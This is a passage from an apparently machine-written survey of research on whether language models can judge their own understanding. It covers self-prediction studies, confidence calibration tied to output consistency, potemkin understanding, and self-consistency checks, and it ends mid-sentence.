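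Moran and Whiting also compared a model's confidence with the consensus of all the models. They asked one or two models per benchmark the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes replies as a rating. The consensus predicted the model's success better than the model's own ratings did in six of seven comparisons, and the seventh was nearly a tie. For Claude 3 Haiku on factual questions, the AUROC was .62 for its own ratings and .75 for the consensus. Asking several other models may therefore be a better way to predict when a model will fail.

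### Why the studies disagree

The table compares how seven of these studies tested for an advantage. "Agreement" refers to questions on which models behave alike.

| Study | What the model or probe predicted | Trained for the task? | How the study handled agreement | Advantage for the model itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A feature of one short response | Yes | Chose prompts with varied responses | Yes |
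| Naphade and colleagues | Words, choices and inputs | No | Chose tasks with varied responses | Yes, on average |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Whether an answer would be right | Yes (probes) | Kept only disagreements | Facts yes, mathematics no |
| Xiao and colleagues | Whether an answer was right | Yes | Kept all questions | No |
| Song and colleagues | Grammar and next words | No | Dropped the grammar items that nearly all models agreed on | No |
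| Moran and Whiting | Whether it could answer | No | Compared models that disagreed | No |
| *Strangers to Themselves* | Rates of behavior over many prompts | Mostly no | Compared with other models' behavior | No |

Agreement could explain why Xiao and colleagues found no advantage on a full set of exam questions while Ashuach and colleagues found one on selected factual questions. It can't explain the results of Song and colleagues or Moran and Whiting, who accounted for agreement and still found no advantage.

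Those two studies used models without special training, and this may matter more. Before fine-tuning, Binder and colleagues' models could barely predict their own behavior either. A model may contain information about itself that it has never learned to put into words, which would also explain why researchers can find such information with probes but not by questioning the model. But Karvonen and colleagues' results show that training isn't enough to produce an advantage. Training can also change the behavior that the model is learning to predict. *Strangers to Themselves* reports this effect in models fine-tuned on their own records. Binder and colleagues accounted for it by training the second model on how the first behaved after fine-tuning.

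A model's advantage in judging itself seems to depend most on the task. The advantage is clearest for things the model determines while processing a single prompt, such as the start of its response or whether it can recall a fact. *Strangers to Themselves* points out that a model's rate of giving in to users over hundreds of conversations isn't present in its hidden states during any one of them, so the model may have nothing to consult. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is not universal or reliable.

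By this reasoning, "Did you recall that answer?" is a more promising question than "How often do you recall answers?" "Would your answer have changed?" falls in between because it concerns a single answer, but to reply by simulating itself, the model would have to process a prompt it has not been given.

### What should count as introspection

Part of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a deliberately lightweight definition: a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In the paper's example, a model judges its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token, by looking at a sentence it has just written.

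Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is too broad. If someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up, you can correctly say whether you have a fever, but you haven't introspected. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same or less computation.

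They also repeated the temperature test with four models. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high when told to write a "crazy" sentence and low when told to write a factual one, whatever the real setting. When comparing very high and very low settings, the models did no better than chance, and no better at judging themselves than at judging other models. The test is difficult, though, because the software applies the temperature after the model has calculated its probabilities, so the setting is never directly present in the hidden states. A model that fails to report its temperature might still be able to report information that is present there.

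Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection excludes facts a model could have learned from its training. The model must correctly report a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the same training data and the same question, would not report. Singh and colleagues use the word in a strong sense that requires both privileged access and one process that monitors another. The table applies these definitions to three ways a model might correctly report that it recited the solution to a riddle.

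| How the model arrives at its report | Lightweight | Binder and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rereads its working, which mentions a well-known riddle | Yes | No | No | No |
| It silently answers an altered riddle and finds that its answer stays the same | Yes | Yes | Arguably no, since anyone can run the model on the altered riddle | No |
| A separate internal process registers that the answer came from memory | Yes | Yes | Yes, if an outsider couldn't find out as cheaply | Yes |

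Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the last two rows, so *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) examines models' internals for evidence that a behavior and the report about it come from a shared process.

Song and colleagues' definition is the most useful one for deciding whether to ask a model about its own answers at all. If a second model flags answers produced by surface matching just as well with the same compute, there is no reason to prefer the first model's own account, though the flags are useful whichever model produces them.

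### Controls for a test of surface matching

A test of surface matching could combine these controls. The model judges its own answers, then judges the same questions with "a capable AI model" in place of "you". A second model judges the same answers with the same information, and a simple classifier predicts the labels from the words of the questions. The model has shown privileged access only if its judgments of its own answers are better than the results from all three controls.

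This comparison works best on questions that one model answered by surface matching and the other by understanding, because a judge can't tell from how famous a question is which model did which. Such questions should be easy to find for some pairs of models. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored Claude Opus 4.6 by 51 points on the altered riddles, so it must have succeeded where Claude failed on about half of them or more. But with this pair, a judge could do well by always guessing that Claude was the one that matched. Researchers would need two models with similar overall scores, so that each model did the matching on about half of the questions.

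It would also help to compare closely related models, to reduce the effect of resemblance, but they probably use surface matching on many of the same questions, which leaves fewer to compare. Even if a model beat its close relative on these questions, it might be responding to something other than how it reached its answer, such as output consistency, which is how strongly its repeated answers concentrate on a single one. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that output consistency was reflected in the confidence of models trained to predict their own accuracy.

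## What models' confidence is based on

Readers judge their understanding by cues, so their judgments are only as good as the cues they use. We can similarly ask what a model's confidence is based on and whether that is related to understanding. Some of the best evidence is about how consistent a model's outputs are, and it suggests that a model could be most confident about the answers it recites.

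### What models learn when they learn to predict their accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering a question, how accurately they would answer it. The multiple-choice questions had four or ten options and covered science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without written reasoning. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the right option.

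Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. The average correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was .04. They then fine-tuned the models and added a probe that turned the final hidden state into a confidence score. On question categories left out of training, the probe's scores had a .73 correlation with accuracy. Some of that improvement may come from using a probe instead of asking for a percentage, because the researchers introduced the probe and the fine-tuning together.

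They also compared the trained scores with output consistency. For a question with $M$ options, to which the model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, consistency is

$$C = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i.$$

The entropy $H$ measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 if it puts everything on one. The formula doesn't depend on which option is right. Some invented cases, in which the right option is always A, show this.

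| | A | B | C | D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably right | .97 | .01 | .01 | .01 | .97 | .88 |
| Reliably wrong | .01 | .97 | .01 | .01 | .01 | .88 |
| Torn between two options | .50 | .50 | 0 | 0 | .50 | .50 |
| Guessing | .25 | .25 | .25 | .25 | .25 | 0 |

In the second row, the model picks the same wrong answer 97 times in 100. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.168 and $\log 4$ is about 1.386, so consistency is $1 - 0.168/1.386 \approx 0.88$, the same as for a model that is reliably right. Confidence based on consistency would therefore be high, even though confidence based on accuracy would be close to 0.

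On medical questions from new topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (.94) than with accuracy (.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's accuracy was often lower. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (.99) than with consistency (.84).

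Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. In arithmetic, the models had trained on adding one-digit numbers and multiplying by longer ones, and the test used multiplication by one-digit numbers. The medical test used topics such as ophthalmology that were missing from the training. When the models trained on arithmetic judged science and medical questions, their confidence also followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy.

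The models seem to have learned to check how settled their answer is, a habit that appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects. They also seem to have learned how well they do on particular kinds of question, which an outside observer could learn by watching them. This second kind of knowledge is much like the belief "I'm good at physics" that may have guided Glenberg and Epstein's students.

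A probe at the end of the network could be detecting consistency directly from the output, where the model's preferences among the options are explicit. The researchers therefore retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine, but most of accuracy's advantage on arithmetic disappeared. This suggests that the network contains information about how consistent the answer will be well before it produces that answer.

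Consistency and accuracy overlap heavily, since a model that is usually right scores high on both. On science and medicine, confidence's correlation with consistency was on average only .12 higher than its correlation with accuracy. People may rely on a similar signal. Caziot and Mamassian found in 2021 that people's confidence in what they had seen was more closely related to how consistently they gave the same answer than to whether they were right.

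### Why recited answers could get high confidence

Memorized answers are typically fluent and consistent. If a riddle's solution appeared many times in a model's training data, the model will probably give that solution almost every time someone asks. Confidence based on consistency should then be high for the original riddle, and should stay high for an altered version if the model keeps giving the old solution. This is an inference, because Yax and colleagues did not identify which answers the models had memorized.

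If confidence is related to understanding only through consistency, the product rule for readers' cues applies here too. Suppose confidence has a correlation of .94 with consistency, as for Qwen3.5-9B on medicine, and we look only at right answers. If the model gives matched and understood answers equally consistently, consistency has a correlation of 0 with understanding, so confidence can't help to tell them apart. If matched answers are more consistent, and the correlation between consistency and understanding is, say, −.3, the product is −.28, and the model would on average be more confident in the answers it had not understood.

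The inference could fail if a model treats any question worded like a riddle as a riddle, since it might invent a different trick each time. A model might also give the old answer to an altered question on some tries and the new answer on others, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the altered table problem in half of its tries. Low consistency would then be a useful warning about the altered question, but it would not show whether a stable, correct answer to the original came from surface matching.

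Some evidence suggests that memorization raises confidence. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compares a normally fine-tuned model with one that over-memorized its training data. The over-memorized model had a larger calibration error (.204 versus .145), and most of its predictions had confidence above .9. These are averages over many questions, so they can't show whether confidence was higher on the items the model had memorized.

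Memorization is not the only source of overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* tested models on some questions that they could partly answer from memorized actuarial tables. It excluded every response whose reasoning showed signs of recalling them, which left 4,188 of 8,261 responses. The models were still overconfident in these, especially on hard questions.

Familiarity can also be a poor guide to truth. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates familiarity from the probabilities models give to words in statements about city locations. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average was .248 for true statements, .240 for false ones and about .02 for synthetic ones. A model that relied on this cue could detect synthetic statements but would barely distinguish true statements from false ones.

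### Confidence on altered questions

A direct test would measure a model's confidence on a familiar question and again on a matched variant that needs a different answer. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest experiment is in Akimitsu's *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). Akimitsu wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and made a second version of each by adding an irrelevant passage, typically about 37 words long. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times. The passage left the right answer unchanged but lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

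In separate conversations, the models rated the difficulty of each version from 1 to 10 without solving it. On average, they rated the versions with the irrelevant passage 0.18 points easier, although they did worse on those versions. The difference in ratings is small and could be due to chance (p = .071), but there is no sign that the models recognized the passage as an obstacle.

On average, the models' answers were about as consistent across the five tries with the passage as without it, so consistency would not have helped the models detect their errors. With the passage, models that have no reasoning mode became slightly more consistent, repeating the same wrong answer, while models that reason by default became slightly less consistent.

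The passage also lowered accuracy more on the problems the models rated easiest, by 17.6 points on the easiest quarter and 6.1 points on the hardest. Part of this difference arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do any worse on it. When Akimitsu left out such cases, the trend shrank by about a quarter and became only marginally significant.

This study tests distraction rather than surface matching. The problems were unpublished, so the models had no memorized answers to repeat. A difficulty rating also differs from confidence in a particular answer. The same design would test surface matching if it used well-known problems with edits that change the right answer.

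Models' confidence does respond to some changes in content. Some questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, had errors in their wording. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that models' average confidence rose after researchers fixed those errors. Similarly, a wrong name in the Moses question lowers people's confidence. However, a faulty question may be confusing in a way that a well-formed variant of a famous riddle is not.

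### How a model arrives at a stated rating

A model's stated confidence of 90% might reflect the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, or it might come from a separate evaluation of the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* supports the second explanation. In Gemma 3 27B, six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break just after the answer explained 38%.

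The researchers also moved that hidden state between questions. Putting the state from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Changing the state just before the answer, which determines the answer's first token, had no such effect.

The model seems to evaluate the answer before it is asked for a rating. It processes text in order, so at the line break it has not yet reached the request. When the researchers blocked its access to the question and answer while it produced the rating, the rating hardly changed, so the model apparently retrieves a stored evaluation.

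A separate evaluation could in principle detect that an answer came from surface matching. But it could also depend on how familiar the answer looks, and these experiments do not show what the evaluation is based on.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took questions that two small models had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the right one, and asked for the confidence again. On some questions, confidence fell sharply. The right answer still appeared as the model's own reply, so attributing it to someone else can't explain the drop. Confidence may have depended on how well the answer agreed with what the model would have said itself, which is close to basing it on consistency.

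Zhao and colleagues used those questions to find the parts of each model that inflate confidence, so the results do not show how often they do so. Removing 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones. Adjusting ten components in one model reduced its calibration error from .49 to .11, but that doesn't show that the model became better at identifying its mistakes.

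### Confidence as willingness to stand by an answer

Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence mainly indicates whether it will stand by its answer. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". The models had not been told about this choice when they gave their ratings.

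Kumaran measured how well the ratings predicted the choice and how well they predicted whether the answer was right:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{choice}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

If ratings reflected only the chance of being right, one might expect them to predict the two about equally well. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and format, however, $\Delta$ averaged .16 in favor of the choice. For token probabilities in models without reasoning, $\Delta$ was close to 0.

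A positive gap isn't conclusive, because if a model withdraws every answer rated below some threshold, the ratings will predict its choices very well even if they are only an imperfect estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of .64, but predicted correctness no better than guessing (.49).

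The hidden states of Gemma 4 31B also predicted whether it would later withdraw an answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Probes reached AUROCs of .94 and .66 respectively just after the model answered, and .68 and .53 before it answered. Kumaran made the model withdraw more answers by shifting its hidden states in the direction associated with low stated confidence, even after removing the part of that direction shared with token probabilities.

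Stated confidence still predicts correctness to some extent, and the models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones. The confidence rating and the choice to withdraw are replies to similar questions about the same answer, so a general tendency toward caution could affect both. The comparison with token probabilities is weaker for reasoning models because their uncertainty is spread over the whole reasoning trace.

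If Kumaran is right, asking "How sure are you?" is an especially poor way to find answers produced by surface matching, because a model may readily stand by a solution it has seen many times. Researchers don't yet know whether this happens, and Kumaran lists the strength of a pattern match among the possible cues they have yet to investigate.

### Wording and habit

A model's confidence may also depend on the phrases in its written reasoning. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, tested nine models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option after the reasoning, then looked for words and phrases that predicted that confidence. In one version of DeepSeek-R1, words such as "looking" and "option" were associated with higher confidence but did not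 help predict accuracy. Phrases about checking for mistakes were associated with lower confidence.

To see whether the phrases caused the confidence, Ozaki and colleagues told the models either to use the five most influential phrases or to avoid them. The results are hard to interpret. In one version of DeepSeek-R1, both instructions slightly reduced the calibration error. In another, the instruction to avoid the phrases cut accuracy from 62% to 25%, so the instruction affected much more than the model's wording. The phrases may be typical of certain kinds of question rather than a cause of the confidence.

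Some of the variation in confidence has little to do with the question. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on matching written answers to authors of different ages. Average confidence ranged from about 62 to 88 out of 100 across the models, but within each model, confidence was at best weakly related to whether the answer was right. The correlation was .12 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong.

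*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern in 72,000 confidence ratings. The best predictor of a rating was, by far, which model gave it. Overall, confidence was unrelated to whether the model had correctly remembered the source of a word. Models were slightly more confident in right answers than in wrong ones when they received no feedback, and slightly less confident when they did.

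Both tasks are unusual, and models' confidence tracks their accuracy better on ordinary factual questions. Still, the results give researchers a reason to compare a model's confidence ratings only with other ratings from the same model, as they do with human readers.

### When confidence reveals difficulty

Surface matching should matter most on questions that a model would struggle to work out, so signals of difficulty are relevant here. Bao and colleagues compared such signals, including token uncertainty, solution length, and how much a model's answers varied over repeated tries and over seven versions of a problem with the same meaning.

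| Signal, among problems the model solved | Average rank correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|
| Longer solution | .54 |
| Answers that differ across rewordings | .49 |
| Answers that differ across repeated tries | .44 |
| Uncertainty about each token | .14 |

In one example, Qwen3-8B solved a problem about complex numbers that 75% of the other models failed. The researchers then reworded it, reordered it, turned it into a dialogue and translated it into Chinese, among other changes. Over the seven versions, the model gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice. The two right answers form one agreeing pair and the three wrong answers form three, so only 4 of the 21 possible pairs agreed. The model did not reliably repeat its original success across the versions, so that success doesn't count as understanding in the sense used here.

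These signals come from watching what a model does, and a model that answers once has no access to most of them. They would also miss some surface matching, because a model can recite a well-known solution briefly and give the same one however the question is worded. A hard problem would then look easy.

### Readers' cues and models' cues

The table pairs cues that readers use with their closest counterparts in models. "Untested" means no study appears to have measured whether a model's confidence follows the cue. Even where confidence follows a cue, nobody seems to have checked whether the cue separates right answers the model reached by understanding from those it reached by surface matching.

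| Cue in readers | Closest counterpart in models | Does models' confidence follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| How easily something comes to mind | Output consistency | Yes, after training (Yax and colleagues) |
| | Token probability | Weakly, in stated ratings (*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*) |
| Belief about one's ability in a subject | Past accuracy on similar questions | Yes, after training and only near the training data (Yax and colleagues) |
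| General belief about one's ability | The model's usual level of confidence | Ratings differ greatly between models (*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*), but the reason is unknown |
| Features of the page, such as length | Irrelevant text in the question | Possibly, in ratings of difficulty (Akimitsu) |
| Noticing that something doesn't make sense | Errors in the question | To some extent (*HLE-Verified*) |
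| Familiarity with the topic | Having seen the question in training | Untested for individual questions |
| Ease of reading | How predictable the question's wording is | Untested |
| Effort | Length of the written reasoning | Untested, though length reflects difficulty (Bao and colleagues) |
| Being able to explain the text later | Explaining the answer in a fresh conversation | Untested |

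## Checking whether a model's answers agree with each other

Researchers can look for shallow answers by asking a model several questions whose answers should agree and checking whether they do, without asking the model about itself. They may reword one question, ask for a definition and then an example, or have the model produce something and later judge it. Some of these checks don't need an answer key.

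### The same question in other words

The simplest check is to ask a question several times and see whether the answer changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *SAC3* that this can miss errors a model makes consistently. They asked a model three times whether 3691 is a prime number. It is, but the model said no each time, twice claiming that 7 and 13 divide it and once that 7 and 19 do. When they asked instead whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, the model correctly said yes, and it also answered two other rewordings correctly.

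Their score is the share of new answers that conflict with the original one. Here it is 0 when the question is repeated and 1 when it is reworded, so the conflict appears only when the question is reworded. They compare each question and answer as a pair, because answering "no" to "Is it composite?" agrees with answering "yes" to "Is it prime?"

On two sets of open-ended questions, their method, which can also consult a second model, identified false answers with AUROCs of .880 and .772, which were 13.8 and 6.7 points higher than repeating the same question achieved. It scored higher on two sets of yes-or-no questions (.994 and .970), but those scores are less informative. Every number in the prime-number set was prime, and the researchers supplied the false answers themselves, so a model that answered yes to every rewording would have contradicted all the false answers without being able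 to identify primes.

Wrong answers that never change are a bigger problem for agreement checks. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model repeats it, in the same or equivalent words, in all 15 further tries. Larger models made far fewer errors that changed between tries, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

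Tan and colleagues then tried several ways of telling wrong answers from right ones in four models. One method groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. Its AUROC was between .82 and .92 on unstable errors but between .36 and .54 on self-consistent ones. This drop was almost inevitable, since they had selected the self-consistent errors for having no spread. The drops in other methods are more informative. The AUROC of P(True), the model's own estimate that its answer is right, fell by .09 to .15, and probes of the hidden states also did worse on self-consistent errors.

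Using a second model helped more. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues improved their probes by adding the hidden states of a second model that had read the answer.

Another way to test an answer is to express uncertainty in the prompt and see whether the response changes. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, find that models' responses tend to stay the same when they are factual and to vary when they are not.

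Researchers can partly replace self-report by rewording a question and checking whether the model's answer changes, instead of asking the model whether it relied on the phrasing. But surface matching can produce the same answer after a rewording, as in the car wash example, and detecting it then still requires a matched variant.

### Defining a concept and then using it

A model that understands a concept should be able to use it as well as define it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but failed to apply it. When they asked it to fill in a missing word in an ABAB poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme. When they asked whether the words rhymed, it said they did not.

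"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" names this false appearance of understanding after the Potemkin villages, facades that supposedly had nothing behind them. The paper argues that an exam covers a tiny share of the possible questions about a concept, but we trust it because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question reveals the mistake.

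To make this precise, let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation $f$ labels each piece valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions $S$ for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

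A person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them all correctly but $f \neq f^*$, and each $x$ it labels wrongly is a potemkin. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people can't, an exam that works for people may not work for models.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions of 32 concepts as keystones: 12 literary techniques (such as the haiku), 9 ideas from game theory (such as the Nash equilibrium), and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). After defining each concept, seven models classified examples as genuine or not, generated examples under constraints (such as an analogy about friendship that contains the word "gravity"), and edited examples to make them fit the concept or stop fitting it.

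The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The failure rates below cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

| | Classifying, as published | Classifying, share wrong | Generating, share wrong | Editing, share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
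| All seven models | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The first two columns differ because of how the researchers scaled the results. Classification is a yes-or-no task, so a model that guesses will be wrong half the time. They doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean no better than guessing. The published figure of 0.55 therefore means the models misclassified about 27% of the examples. The researchers did not double the rates for generating and editing, where guessing would rarely succeed.

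### Whether a definition is a fair test

The formal definition depends on what people would do, but the study tested no people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes this its main criticism. Students memorize definitions to pass exams, so a correct definition doesn't prove that a person understands the concept either. In Kintsch's terms, a definition can come from the textbase, without a situation model. If so, definitions aren't keystones, and some people would have potemkin understanding too.

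The post also objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger. This objection is fair for classification, but the post then halves all three columns, although only the first was doubled, so its figure of 20% for generating and editing is too low. Its author guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, which seems likely for haiku but is unclear for the pseudocertainty effect.

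Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They simulated stricter keystones that required several correct classifications as well as a definition, and found that models passing them did only modestly better on further questions. But they seem to have counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right. A model that was right 90% of the time would get all ten right for only about 35% of concepts. They also give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but these examples can't show how often people fail.

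Some tasks tested more than the concept. In game theory, one task asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs, sometimes with no repeated numbers, that had an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain without someone else losing). A model could understand Pareto optimality and still miscount the outcomes. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory generation task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of the generation or editing tasks on psychological biases. Game theory also accounted for 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that subject rather than the other two.

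The labels are also open to question. For psychological biases, models had to judge whether a Reddit poster showed a given bias, and the majority vote of three psychologists counted as the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 41% of these cases but only 9% of the game theory examples, where the answer can be calculated. Some of its "errors" on the Reddit posts may be reasonable disagreements with the psychologists about a stranger's state of mind.

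A model that defines slant rhyme correctly but then picks words that don't rhyme has not understood slant rhyme in the sense used here, even if people do the same.

All seven models are now old, and no published study appears to have rerun the benchmark on current ones. Related work suggests that the gap has not closed. *CORE* (2025) reports that after failing a math exercise, models could usually recite the concept it depended on. GPT-4o, for example, correctly stated the rational root theorem after failing to use it. This result starts from failed exercises, so it can't show how often a model that knows a theorem will misapply it.

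*KLEAR* (2026) is better controlled. It tests eight models in Korean with questions that need the same knowledge but make increasing demands on applying it. None of the models did better at the highest level than at the one below. When the prompt supplied the necessary knowledge, all but one model got at least 83.3% of the middle-level questions right, but accuracy at the highest level ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised those highest-level scores by 2.9 to 15.3 points. A gap between the two levels remains, but it is small for the best model in that setting.

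### Asking a model to judge its own output

A model that misuses a concept might have a coherent but mistaken idea of it, or no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate conversation, they asked each model whether each item it had written was an example of the concept. They call the rate at which these judgments disagreed with the original labels incoherence, and they doubled this rate too.

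The average score was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini (1.5% of cases) to 0.64 for GPT-4o (32%). Models trained to reason before answering were generally more coherent.

Coherence is not competence, though, as a comparison with the generation tasks shows.

| Game theory | Failed to generate a valid example | Disagreed with its own examples |
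|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 100% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 52% |

The model with the fewest failures also disagreed with itself most often, while Qwen2-VL failed every time and rarely disagreed with itself. However, the two columns come from different prompts, and the first covers only nine tasks per model.

A third test in the same study needs no human grading after the first step. A model answers a question from an exam benchmark. If the answer is right, the model writes five related questions, answers them, and writes a subtly wrong version of each answer. It then grades both versions without being told where they came from. Its grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, or 0.62 on the doubled scale.

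The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. If the model rejects its own answer, it misunderstood something, either when it wrote the answer (if the answer is bad) or when it graded it (if the answer is good). If it accepts a bad answer, the test misses a misunderstanding, so the true rate must be higher than the measured one.

A model's answers can disagree for reasons other than surface matching, such as an arithmetic mistake. Under the grading prompt, the model should also accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, is correct, so it could reject an answer over a clumsy sentence. And if the model fails to insert the subtle error, it may correctly grade the "wrong" version as right and still count as having contradicted itself.

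Even where the argument holds, the test doesn't show which of the two replies was wrong. In the study's own example, a Claude model wrote a question about two people at a family reunion. The first person's father's grandfather was the brother of the second person's mother's grandfather. The model answered that the two are third cousins, then rejected this answer. The answer was right, so anyone using this check to find bad answers would have thrown out a good one. The brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins, and their great-grandchildren, the two people at the reunion, are third cousins.

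A model's mistakes in judging its own outputs can distort a measure of its consistency. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of a model's 100 outputs are faulty, and that it misjudges one in ten of both the faulty and the sound ones. It rejects 18 faulty outputs and 8 sound ones, so nearly a third of its 26 rejections are mistaken. Now suppose that 15 of the faulty outputs come from a misunderstanding that also affects the model's judgment. It accepts those 15, rejects the other 5, and still rejects 8 sound ones. With 13 rejections instead of 26, it looks twice as consistent by this measure, although its outputs are no better and it catches only 5 faults instead of 18.

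### The consistency dilemma

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, studied this problem in newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told a model to produce output with a certain property, then asked it separately whether the output had that property. Generator-evaluator agreement is how often the model said yes. They ran 12 tests on ten models, using 491 concepts that the models identified in benchmark questions.

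In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to solve it. In other tests, it lists a concept's properties and later checks the list. Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line on a soccer field as an example, described it as clearly marked and strategically important, and then answered that it did not have all the attributes the model had listed.

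Four tests concern reasons. In the one closest to surface matching, the model must answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation, without letting on. In a separate call, it sees the result and has to say whether the answer is right and the explanation wrong. To compare tests with different chances of success by guessing, Mancoridis and Hitzig convert the agreement rate $C$ to

$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C - p}{1 - p},$$

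where $p$ is the rate expected from guessing. The models agreed with themselves 79% of the time on this test, which gives $(.79 - .50)/.50 = .58$.

| The model's task | Agreement | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right reason | 83% | .66 |
| Right answer, wrong reason | 79% | .58 |
| Wrong answer, wrong reason | 90% | .79 |
| Right answer, incomplete reason | 46% | −.08 |

The models recognized incomplete explanations no better than chance. They also differed greatly from one another. On right answers with wrong reasons, GPT-4o scored a perfect 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05.

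GPT-4o's result is surprising because it was the least coherent model in the earlier study. Its answers also agreed with each other almost perfectly on several of the new tests involving examples and attributes. The two studies used different concepts and prompts, so a model's consistency evidently depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

Is a consistent model also a reliable one? Mancoridis and Hitzig compared their scores with a collection of 215 mistakes that models had made in medical conversations and that physicians had confirmed. In one, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and asks if it is anxiety, and the model discusses anxiety at length before mentioning emergency care. For each model and medical concept, they took the share of known mistakes that the model repeated, $Y$, and fitted

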